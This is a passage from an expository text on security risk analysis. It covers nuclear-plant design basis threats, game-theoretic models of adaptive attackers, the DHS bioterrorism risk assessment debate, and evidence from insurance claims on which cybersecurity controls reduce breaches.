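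A government can also deal with such a threat through building design. In 2009 the NRC began requiring developers of new reactors to show that the core would survive the impact of a large airliner. It dropped the rule in January 2026. Reason's *Nuclear Power Regulators Scrap Rule Saying New Reactors Must Withstand 9/11-Style Plane Crashes* (2026) welcomed the change, arguing that the rule had added no safety and had helped delay two reactors in Georgia. It noted that even the NRC had said in 2009 that compliance wasn't necessary for adequate protection.

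### A dispute over where to draw the line

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC revised its design basis threat for power plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the revision in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The NRC's threat analysts had started from attacks around the world. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, and for each weapon they considered who had used it, where, how often and against what sort of target.

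In January 2003, the NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry and others. The industry's trade association objected to three parts of it in particular:

| Part of the draft | The industry's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A large vehicle bomb | Such bombs were unlikely, the authorities would probably detect one, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | The analysts reduced it to the size the industry proposed |
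| Certain weapons | One would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | The analysts removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
| An insider who actively uses violence | Defending against one would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, plus $5 million a year | The commissioners kept the insider but let sites reduce the likelihood through background checks and other screening |

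The analysts had good evidence for including the two weapons that the commissioners removed. Authorities had found one in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner argued that these were the weapons of an "enemy of the United States", which plants don't have to defend against. That exemption dates from 1967, when officials were thinking of a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

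NRC officials told the GAO that the analysts had changed the draft because of further study of the intelligence, not because the industry objected. The GAO did not show otherwise, but it concluded that the process gave the appearance of industry influence. To finish sooner, the same analysts had assessed the threat while collecting the industry's comments. The GAO also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle. Officials replied that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, and that their written votes explained their reasons. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, went further and called the industry's influence inappropriate.

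The IAEA allows cost to be considered, but in the third step, after the analysts have decided which adversaries are credible. The order matters because analysts might leave out a weapon for either of two reasons. If terrorists are unlikely to use it, nobody needs to prepare for it. If they might use it but plants can't afford to stop them, the police or the army have to be ready instead. When analysts consider likelihood and cost together, people outside the process can't tell which reason applied. The NRC later changed its procedure. According to a GAO follow-up, the threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before the analysts have any role in collecting comments. Another branch evaluates the comments first.

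People still disagree about how sites should meet the standard. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to keep the design basis threat but drop the rule that each plant must have at least ten armed responders. Sites could also rely partly on the police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the commission's approval. The commission expects the full set of changes, which also loosens the rules on drug testing, to save at least $45 million a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that police officers might arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. It also says guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

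The clinic's sensitivity test shows why this is hard to settle with numbers. Assuming an invented cost of $100 billion for a successful attack, the $45 million saving would disappear if the changes raised the yearly chance of such an attack anywhere in the country by 0.045 percentage points. The historical record is far too short to detect a difference that small, since even 50 years without a successful attack would show only that the chance is probably below 6% a year. Mock attacks on the plants are better evidence of whether a smaller force could cope. Under the proposal, each site would still hold a full exercise every year, but each guard would have to take part only once every three years.

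## Allowing for adversaries who respond to the defence

The risk calculations for the clinic treated each threat as if it would stay the same after the defender acted. That is reasonable for natural events and most accidents, since building a flood wall doesn't change where the rain falls and buying a backup server doesn't make a disk more likely to fail. But burglars who see a new lock on one house can try the house next door, and terrorists who learn that a station has guards can pick another station. An accurate estimate of where such adversaries will strike may therefore become wrong once the defender acts on it.

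### Faults in the risk formula

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that the usual risk formula is a poor guide to spending on defence against terrorists, partly because its terms are correlated. Adversaries prefer targets that are valuable or poorly defended, so a change in vulnerability also changes the threat.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Thieves make one attempt a year on a museum and one on a depot, and either would lose $1 million in a successful theft. The museum's defences fail 30% of the time. The depot's fail only on the one day in ten when nobody locks the gate and anyone can walk in.

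| | Average vulnerability | Yearly risk, using the average | Yearly risk if the thieves watch and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Depot | 10% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Thieves who watch the depot will come on a day when the gate is open, so they will always succeed. An analyst could correct the formula by entering 100% for the depot's vulnerability, meaning the chance that an attempt succeeds, but only by knowing how the thieves choose their day. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the same point about an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often, so an analyst needs some idea of the attacker's patience to estimate vulnerability.

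Cox also objects that risks calculated with the formula can't be added together. If a group has one bomb and could use it at either of two stations, guarding one may move the attack to the other. The total risk then falls by less than the drop the formula shows at the guarded station.

### A game with two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, worth 10 and 6 to both the defender and an attacker who will strike once. An attack on an unguarded target always succeeds, and an attack on a guarded one succeeds 20% of the time. These numbers are invented.

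An analyst who studies past attacks might conclude that there is an 80% chance of an attack on the first target and a 20% chance of one on the second. If those odds stay fixed, guarding the first target gives an expected loss of

0.8 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8.

Guarding the second would give 8.24, so guarding the first is better if the attacker doesn't respond to the defence. But an attacker who knows that the guard is always at the first target can expect to gain only 2 there, compared with 6 at the second. The attacker will therefore choose the second, and the expected loss will be 6.

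The defender can do better by placing the guard at random. If the guard is at the first target with probability *p*, an attack there causes an expected loss of 10 − 8*p*, and an attack on the second target causes 1.2 + 4.8*p*. An attacker who knows *p* will choose the target with the larger expected loss.

| Time the guard spends at the first target | Loss if the attacker hits the first | Loss if the attacker hits the second | Loss from the attacker's better choice |
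|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 69% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

The best value of *p* makes the two losses equal. Solving 10 − 8*p* = 1.2 + 4.8*p* gives *p* = 8.8/12.8, or about 69%, and an expected loss of 4.5 wherever the attacker goes.

Whether this is better than always guarding the first target depends on what the attacker knows.

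| What the attacker knows | Guard always at the first target | Guard there 69% of the time, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the guard, so the odds stay at 80:20 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The guard's habits, but not today's position | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Where the guard is today | 6.0 | 7.25 |

Randomising is the best choice only in the middle row. It wastes effort against an attacker who isn't paying attention. It also backfires against one who can look through the fence before striking, because on 31% of days that attacker finds the more valuable target unguarded.

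Security agencies have used game models for decisions of this kind. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, agencies have used them to plan dog patrols and vehicle checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, the assignment of US air marshals to international flights, and Coast Guard patrols. This shows that the models are practical, but not that they have prevented attacks.

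### Attackers who do their own research

An attacker can make a defender's estimate wrong without learning anything about the defences. In an example from Brown and Cox, an attacker who cares only about succeeding can afford one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on defending against one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

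Plan B looks better for the attacker, so a conventional analyst would predict B and spend the whole budget on stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker will use it. Otherwise the attacker will switch to A, which then has a 30% chance of success. Dividing the budget would save 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives on average.

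| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker can't check plan B | Lives saved if the attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on plan B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Budget divided | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct in both columns. The answer changed because the attacker could learn more before choosing.

When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that is dividing the budget, which leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with up to 180,000 for concentrating on B. A defender willing to estimate the chance that the attacker can check plan B could use that estimate instead, and dividing the budget saves more lives on average if the chance is above five in eight. The example therefore counts against estimating the attacker's choice directly, but it doesn't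 rule out using probabilities.

In another example from Brown and Cox, experts rank five kinds of attack from most to least likely, and an attacker sees the list. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks that the experts considered most likely never happen. The Combating Terrorism Center objects that this assumes the attacker knows how the analysts assigned their probabilities, and that the argument would lead to calculating no probabilities at all. The objection is fair in the case of the leaked list, but the example of plans A and B works even if the defender's analysis stays secret. Attackers can also see guards and barriers without reading the analysis behind them.

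### The dispute over bioterrorism

A 2004 presidential directive led the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the country's biological threats every two years. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the first assessment, which DHS completed in 2006. That assessment ranked 28 biological agents, including a drug-resistant strain of anthrax, by the risk each posed in the hands of terrorists.

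The method came from studies of accidents at nuclear reactors. Analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step from the decision to attack through to the number of deaths. Dozens of experts on biological weapons estimated the probabilities at the branches, such as the chance that terrorists would choose a certain agent and the chance that they would acquire it. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the likelihood of that scenario, and used computer models of disease to estimate how many people it would harm.

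DHS asked the National Academies' National Research Council to review its biological threat risk assessment. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, the committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The committee thought the probability of each choice should be derived from an analysis of what terrorists want and can do, rather than from an expert's estimate. It also criticised the disease models for needing data that nobody had.

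Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, illustrate the main objection to event trees with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aeroplanes as weapons. An analyst who multiplied these by the number of deaths would have considered the risk insignificant. The example isn't quite fair to event trees, because the method adds up the risks of all scenarios. The total can be large even though any one detailed scenario is unlikely in advance.

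Suppose a group could use any of ten agents, nine of which would kill 100 people and one of which would kill 10,000. If experts think each is equally likely, the expected number of deaths from an attack is 1,090. If the group knows which agent is deadliest and can get it, the number is 10,000. Treating the choice as random would understate the danger by a factor of about nine and make the nine weaker agents seem more important than they are.

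So a lot depends on how much terrorists know. DHS (2008), in its reply to a draft of the review, argued that the committee credited them with far too much knowledge. Even the US government, after a decade of developing sophisticated models, couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and DHS doubted that terrorists would have anything comparable. Their choice depends on the damage they expect to do, which may be very different from the damage they would do. In the example, a group with no idea which agent is deadliest might as well choose at random, and 1,090 would be the right figure.

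DHS also denied that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. It said its analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and how they make decisions before giving probabilities. A simpler decision analysis that DHS ran alongside the event tree had matched 75% to 80% of the priorities. This gives some reassurance about the calculations, but both analyses could rest on the same mistaken beliefs about terrorists.

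Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a university centre on the economics of terrorism, wrote an argument for probabilistic methods that DHS (2008) attached to its reply. They accepted that attack probabilities are the hardest part to estimate, but argued that relative judgments are easier. Many people would agree, for example, that an attack with radioactive material is more likely than one with a nuclear bomb, because it is less difficult. Analysts can estimate the probabilities under existing defences, then estimate them again whenever someone proposes a new one. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), written with three colleagues, makes the same case.

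They had also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic analysis and event trees are useful for terrorism, and the two with reservations wanted to add other methods without dropping these. The poll only weakly supports the 2006 assessment, because the specialists were answering a general question and may not have known the assessment.

In a later exchange, Ezell called it obvious that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They pointed to an invented set of past attacks from their earlier article:

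| | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is about twice as likely as type A to succeed for each kind of attacker. But an analyst who can see only the bottom row would spend the budget on type A, which seems four times as likely to succeed because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If better defences against A pushed attackers to B, their success rate would roughly double. The example is somewhat strained, because it's hard to see why the elite attackers chose type A a thousand times when B worked so much better, unless A did more damage. Still, it shows that accurate figures on past attacks can lead an analyst to choose the wrong defence if they leave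 out something the attackers know.

Brown and Cox also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to argue that experts' forecasts of what other countries and combatants will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. That now looks too pessimistic, since an hour of training improved political forecasts in the tournaments that Chang and colleagues studied. But no adversary in those tournaments was reading the forecasts and acting to prove them wrong.

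The published criticisms are less independent than they may seem, because Parnell chaired the National Research Council (2008) committee and Brown and Cox were members. On the other side, Steve Bennett, who co-wrote the 2010 article, had managed the DHS assessment. DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt, in later assessments, the recommendations it considered credible and practical.

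The committee was right that a fixed attack probability is unsuitable for comparing defences, because a defence may change that probability. Ezell and von Winterfeldt proposed estimating it again for each new defence. This is sound in principle, but to do it well, the experts have to work out how the attacker would see the new defence and what else the attacker could do, which is most of what the committee was asking for. DHS had the stronger argument about the committee's own models, which can overestimate terrorists.

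### Attacker–defender models

In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) model the choices of both sides. The defender invests, the attacker decides what to do, and the defender then responds to the attack. Chance still determines outcomes such as whether the authorities detect the attack and how many people it harms. Brown, Carlyle and Wood use the same order of moves in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the council's review, to find the investment that minimises the worst expected damage.

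In a small invented example, a government can afford only one of three purchases. Terrorists see what it bought and release whichever of two diseases would then kill more people.

| Purchase | Deaths from disease X | Deaths from disease Y | Expected deaths at fixed odds of 80:20 | Deaths if the terrorists respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for X | 20,000 | 60,000 | 28,000 | 60,000 |
| Vaccine for Y | 100,000 | 10,000 | 82,000 | 100,000 |
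| More hospital capacity | 50,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 50,000 |

The vaccine for X is clearly the best purchase if the odds are fixed, but hospital capacity is better if the terrorists respond, because it also helps against the disease they would switch to. The National Research Council similarly distinguishes vaccines, which mostly help against one threat, from recovery plans and communication systems, which may help against all of them.

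The order of moves also affects what a defender should keep secret. The council assumes that terrorists will notice large investments, but terrorists may not know how well the investments would work. The council advises hiding this information if it would make them switch to a more damaging attack. There is little point in putting much effort into hiding it if it wouldn't affect their choice. Brown and Cox add that showing strong defences can sometimes discourage an attack altogether.

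Parnell and colleagues tested their model only on made-up data, so their results demonstrate the method but don't establish anything about bioterrorism. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), they say using the model requires no major research programme on adversaries, "only the willingness to change" perspectives. They would still use probabilistic analysis to assess adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks.

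They are too optimistic about the research. A model of an attacker's choice needs the attacker's goals, options and knowledge as inputs, and the game with two targets shows how much the goals can matter. Suppose the second target has symbolic importance, and the attackers value the targets at 3 and 9 instead of 10 and 6. The defender could then keep the guard at the second target 87% of the time, and the attackers would still choose it because the first means so little to them. The expected loss would be only 1.8.

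If the defender is wrong and the attackers have the same goals as those in the original game, they will hit the first target and the expected loss will be about 9. The original schedule, with the guard at the first target 69% of the time, limits the expected loss to 4.5 in both cases. The new schedule is therefore worth using only if the defender is at least 63% sure of the attackers' goals.

This is one reason modellers often assume the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. The council notes that if terrorists have some other goal, the defender will do better than the model predicts. The assumption is safe in that sense, but it can lead to a worse choice of defence. A defender who knew the attackers' real goals could cut the loss from 4.5 to 1.8. The next section covers defences that can be chosen without assuming anything about the attacker's goals.

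Game theory also usually assumes that each side knows the other's goals and options. The Combating Terrorism Center considers this a serious limitation, because real attackers and defenders act on partial and unequal information. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a hybrid method, called adversarial risk analysis, that drops this assumption. The defender describes what the attackers might want and know, gives each possibility a probability, and works out what they would do in each case. The result is a probability for each attack, as Ezell and von Winterfeldt wanted, and it changes with the defence, as the committee wanted. The 63% threshold comes from a calculation of this kind.

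A cheaper option is red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. The council recommends it to help decision makers find out what they have overlooked about their opponents. The players need to understand the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs, or they will do what they themselves would find sensible. The exercise can reveal a weakness, but it doesn't directly show which of several defences is worth buying.

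### How far attackers shift

When attackers move from a protected target to another one, criminologists call it displacement. In the game with two targets, the guard reduces the expected loss from 9.2 to 2.8 if nobody shifts. If a fraction *d* of the attackers who would have hit the first target go to the second instead, the loss is 2.8 + 3.2*d*. Even if all of them shift, the loss is 6, still well below 9.2. The random schedule, with an expected loss of 4.5, becomes the better choice once more than about 53% of them would shift. To choose between the two, a defender only needs to estimate whether the fraction is above or below that threshold.

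Some attacks do fit the idea that attackers look for a weak point. The council recounts how terrorists destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 by checking a bag containing a bomb onto a flight from Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. Workers transferred the bag in Frankfurt and again in London, and neither airport inspected it because each assumed that someone had already done so in Malta. Stricter checks on passengers boarding in London would not have stopped the attack. But a single attack can't show how often terrorists would give up, or do something else, if the weak point were fixed.

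Data on many attacks are more mixed. A study of terrorist attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004, summarised by the Combating Terrorism Center, found that terrorists were more likely to hit places that were easy to reach from their home bases and from international borders, places near symbolic centres of government, and more heavily Jewish areas. Both convenience and the value of the target seem to have mattered. If so, making one target harder to reach should shift some attacks elsewhere, but attackers who want a particular symbol may have no good substitute, and those who depend on a nearby base are limited to targets within reach of it.

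The same study found that a long period without an attack meant lower risk in most places but higher risk in important ones, such as the national capital. So the rule of thumb for estimating a rate from quiet years could be misleading for a prominent target. The study describes where and when terrorists struck, but it doesn't measure what happened after a particular target gained protection.

To measure displacement, a researcher would have to compare attacks before and after a new defence, both at the protected target and wherever the attackers might go instead. Those alternatives can be hard to identify, because attackers may change their weapon or timing as well as their target. Displacement is also hard to isolate in breach reports. Harder logins may have caused some of the shift from stolen passwords to software flaws in Verizon's data, but slower repair of those flaws could produce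 the same figures.

Without a measured rate of displacement, a defender can still work out how much displacement would make a defence not worth its cost. The clinic expected faster patching to remove $96,000 of ransomware risk a year at a cost of $40,000. If half the attackers it blocked got in through fake emails instead, patching would remove $48,000 of risk, which is still more than it costs. It would stop being worthwhile if more than about 58% of them found another way in.

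Criminals who send the same attack to thousands of organisations will often move on to a different victim instead. The clinic's risk still falls by the full $96,000, but the hospital down the road may be attacked in its place. A government deciding whether to subsidise the patching should count the hospital's losses too, so it could value the same defence at much less than the clinic does.

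## Choosing defences when the adversary's goals are unknown

In the game with two targets, a defender who guessed wrong about the attackers' goals lost about twice as much as one who made no guess. Instead of guessing, a defender can choose defences that would help whatever the adversary's goal turned out to be.

The best argument for choosing defences without knowing the adversary's goals is that adversaries with different goals often need the same things. A thief who wants to sell a clinic's records, a gang that wants to encrypt them for ransom and a spy who wants to read one minister's file may all get in through the same outdated program. Fixing the program hinders all three, even if the clinic doesn't know which of them it faces. Versions of this idea exist in computer security, cryptography, defence policy and emergency planning.

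### Baseline defences

A baseline is a standard set of measures that everyone adopts, whatever threats they face. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has five: firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the internet; secure settings in place of factory passwords and other defaults; control over who has an account; protection against malware; and prompt software updates. Firms need a certificate to bid for some government contracts, and the UK government reports 38,591 basic certificates in the year to June 2025. Many organisations work through longer compliance lists, as New York City did before its trial of threat modeling.

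The Cyber Essentials scheme assumes that attackers are opportunists and that many of them aren't experts. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) assessed how well it would have protected against 45 real breaches from a security company's files. They drew a tree for each attack and marked the points where a defence could have interrupted it. At the earliest point, the scheme's five measures alone could have stopped 25 of the 45 attacks. Another 19 needed an extra measure as well, such as staff training or monitoring, and one needed only the extra measure. The five measures were less effective once the attacker was inside. Over the whole course of the attacks, they alone could have blocked 108 of the 209 steps.

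The researchers judged with hindsight, and a firewall that should have stopped an attack may be misconfigured in practice. But the sample contains only successful attacks. It omits attacks that the five measures stopped at other firms, which makes the scheme look weaker than it is.

### Worst-case design

Cryptographers define the adversary entirely by what it can do. The designer of a messaging system might assume that the attacker can read, alter and delay all network traffic, but can't solve a certain mathematical problem in any reasonable time. The designer then tries to prove that such an attacker could not read the messages. A valid proof covers both a jealous husband and an intelligence agency, because it doesn't depend on motives. A design basis threat also specifies the adversary's abilities, but the people who write one first consider which adversaries are plausible.

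Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives the example of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to. It is secure as long as attackers cannot solve the mathematical problem behind it. Herley points out that most of the effort goes into analysing and programming the method, which is done once. This helps explain why worst-case design suits cryptography, where one design can serve millions of people with different enemies. It would suit railway stations badly, since each station would need its own guards every day.

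A security guarantee applies only to the attacks its assumptions cover. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its makers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and showed that programs running on it could not read each other's secrets. A few years later, researchers published Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in processor timing. The proof was correct, but its model of the computer left out timing. Herley and van Oorschot explain in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that only observation can show how well a mathematical model fits the world.

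### Capabilities and all hazards

During the Cold War, American planners designed their forces mainly around a war with the Soviet Union. In the RAND study *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Davis calls this a trick that worked because the Soviet threat was so large and varied that forces built to meet it could do almost anything else. In the 1990s, planners planned instead for two wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed larger threats from both than seemed likely.

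The US Department of Defense's 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* adopted a "capabilities-based" approach. The department reasoned that it couldn't know who would threaten the country decades later, but could anticipate how an enemy might fight. Aircraft and ships take many years to develop and stay in service for decades, so the country may end up facing a different enemy from the one they were designed to fight.

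USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) argues that planners who imagine a nameless enemy on a featureless battlefield buy the wrong weapons. A short-range stealth fighter makes sense in Europe, which has plenty of airfields. Range and payload matter more than stealth in the Pacific, where distances are huge and the only practical base for short-range fighters against China is Okinawa, which Chinese missiles could destroy. The essay is less convincing when it blames capability-based planning for failing to deter al-Qaeda and Russia, since nobody knows what they would have done if the Pentagon had planned differently. It also credits a doctrine written for fighting the Red Army in Europe with producing the force that fought Iraq in 1991. That force was useful against an enemy it wasn't built for, much as Davis says.

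Davis considers the contrast between capabilities-based and "threat-based" planning misleading. Capabilities-based planners still study threats, but they refuse to depend on one or two fixed scenarios. A helicopter designer doesn't know where the aircraft will fly, but one who has thought about many possible wars is more likely to make it work in mountains and in dust storms that wear away the blades. On this view, the planners who bought too many short-range fighters had considered too few scenarios, and the remedy is to add scenarios set in the Pacific.

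Emergency planners use a similar approach called all-hazards planning. A town may not know whether its next disaster will be a flood, a chemical leak or an epidemic, but in almost any of them it will need a way to warn people, backup power, medical care and someone in charge. It can prepare these once, then add whatever a particular hazard requires, such as iodine tablets for people who live near a nuclear plant. Some common preparations can still do harm in a particular disaster, since a crowded shelter that protects people from a flood could spread infection during an epidemic.

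Cyber Essentials is mostly about keeping attackers out. Badva and colleagues question this, because a scheme that includes only prevention relies on its designers identifying every necessary measure in advance. They suggest adding backups, which help a firm recover from ransomware however it got in. Backups would also have helped when a cat caused a Google data centre to lose power.

### Evidence that goals often matter little

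The evidence for general defences is strongest where the attackers are ordinary criminals. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) summarises claims data from the insurer Coalition. Software flaws were the most common way in for ransomware, at 38% of incidents, which reflects criminals' use of automated tools to search for machines that lack updates, whoever owns them. Firms with staff remote login pages visible from the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as firms without them. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, also attributes many incidents to basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and missing updates.

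Even a correct guess about an adversary can go out of date. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports figures from another insurer, At-Bay. Among ransomware claims where investigators identified the entry point, the share that began with a virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect from outside, rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Email did not cause a single ransomware claim in 2025, so a firm that had planned in 2023 around gangs that send malicious emails would have been defending the wrong entry point two years later.

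However, the gangs wanted a ransom throughout and changed only their methods. The figures therefore count against an old compliance list as much as against an old threat model, since a list that required email filters and ignored VPNs would have become just as outdated.

Attackers can also hide their goals, as they may have done with NotPetya. A victim who believed the ransom demand might have expected to get their files back by paying. A victim with good backups could restore the files whatever the attackers wanted.

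### Which general defences work

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared organisations' defences with what later happened to those organisations. The studies measured things too differently for a simple average, so Woods and Seymour looked for defences that consistently did well compared with others in the same study.

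Reducing the number of exposed systems came first. This includes closing unused connections and switching off unneeded features, often called hardening. Installing software updates quickly came second. In one study, firms that ran software too old to receive updates were 3.69 times as likely to make an insurance claim.

The largest effect for hardening comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), for which the insurance broker matched clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Each ratio below is the chance of a claim among firms without a defence divided by the chance among firms with it.

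| Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| A second login check | 1.44 |

Firms that had not hardened their systems were about 5.6 times as likely to make a claim as those that had. The low score for a second login check is surprising, because a study of Microsoft accounts found that such a check cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may leave some accounts without the check, and an attacker needs only one. Marsh's clients may also be large firms with more determined attackers. Even a general defence works better against some adversaries than others. In a study of Google accounts, a check on the user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with a fake message or website, but only 76%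 of attacks aimed at a particular person.

Some exposure is unavoidable. Among web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in criminal abuse of their networks. Dozens of security metrics explained only another 3%.

Two years later, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) repeated the comparison and again ranked hardening first, followed by software that detects and stops attacks on individual devices, monitoring, staff training, and planning for incidents. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of computers with the detection software was associated with a 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those falls compound, a firm with the software on every computer would have about 34% fewer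 breaches than one with none.

Fast updates ranked second in the review but didn't reach Marsh's top five. This may be because many of the studies in the review scanned firms' systems from outside and could detect missing updates, while Marsh relied on firms' own answers. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms that set a deadline for critical updates rose from 53% to 89% between Marsh's two reports, but a firm that sets a deadline can still miss it.

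This matters for compliance lists because they usually record whether a firm has a defence, while both Marsh and the review found that how well the firm uses it matters more. Woods and Seymour conclude that the evidence doesn't support making particular measures compulsory. A rule to fix every vulnerability within a set number of days would waste effort, since attackers only ever exploit about 5% of them. Woods and Seymour prefer the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, which firms can use to decide what to fix first. Compiling that list depends on observing attackers' behaviour but doesn't require a theory of their goals.

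### What the claims data cannot show

The UK government announced that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 92% fewer insurance claims, "proving it works". A correlation can't prove that, because careful firms are more likely to get a certificate and also less likely to have an incident. In this invented example, the certificate has no effect at all:

| | Firms | Claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
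| Careful firms with a certificate | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Careless firms with a certificate | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| **All firms with a certificate** | 900 | 13 | 1.4% |
| Careful firms without one | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Careless firms without one | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| **All firms without one** | 1,100 | 47 | 4.3% |

Firms with a certificate have a claim rate 66% lower than the rest, entirely because more of them are careful. For this difference in carefulness to produce a 92% gap, careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones. That seems high, so if the government was comparing claims per firm, the five measures probably account for part of the gap. If it was comparing total numbers of claims, the 92% figure means very little, because few of Britain's millions of businesses have a certificate.

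A simple comparison of security spending and attacks could also make good defences look useless. Banks spend heavily on security and still suffer many attacks, because criminals are especially interested in them. Firms may also buy a defence because they have had a breach. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025), a survey, found that breached organisations ranked security reports and dashboards differently from other organisations, and suggests that some may have adopted them after a breach.

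A defence's effect is hard to measure once almost every firm uses it, because few firms are left for comparison. Between 90% and 100% of the firms in Marsh's data now use a second login check, so if the check stopped working next year, comparing firms with and without it would be slow to reveal the failure.

The data also can't show what would happen if everyone adopted a defence, because some of the attackers it stops may move to other firms. A defence that does well in insurers' records may do nothing against a patient spy, whose thefts rarely appear there. The records also differ between insurers, as At-Bay's average claim reached a record $221,000 while Coalition's fell by 19% to $116,000.

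None of the studies in the review was a randomised trial. Woods and Seymour still trust the top two results, because several kinds of study agree on them and the explanation is simple: an attacker can't use a closed connection. Most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell, but it favours routine maintenance over products, which makes bias somewhat less of a concern.

### The case against preparing for everyone

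General defences can miss the adversary who matters most, such as a roommate with a key. A hospital could follow all five Cyber Essentials measures perfectly while an employee who is allowed to open patient records copies them to sell. The hospital will check what employees do with the records they open only if someone has first thought of this threat.

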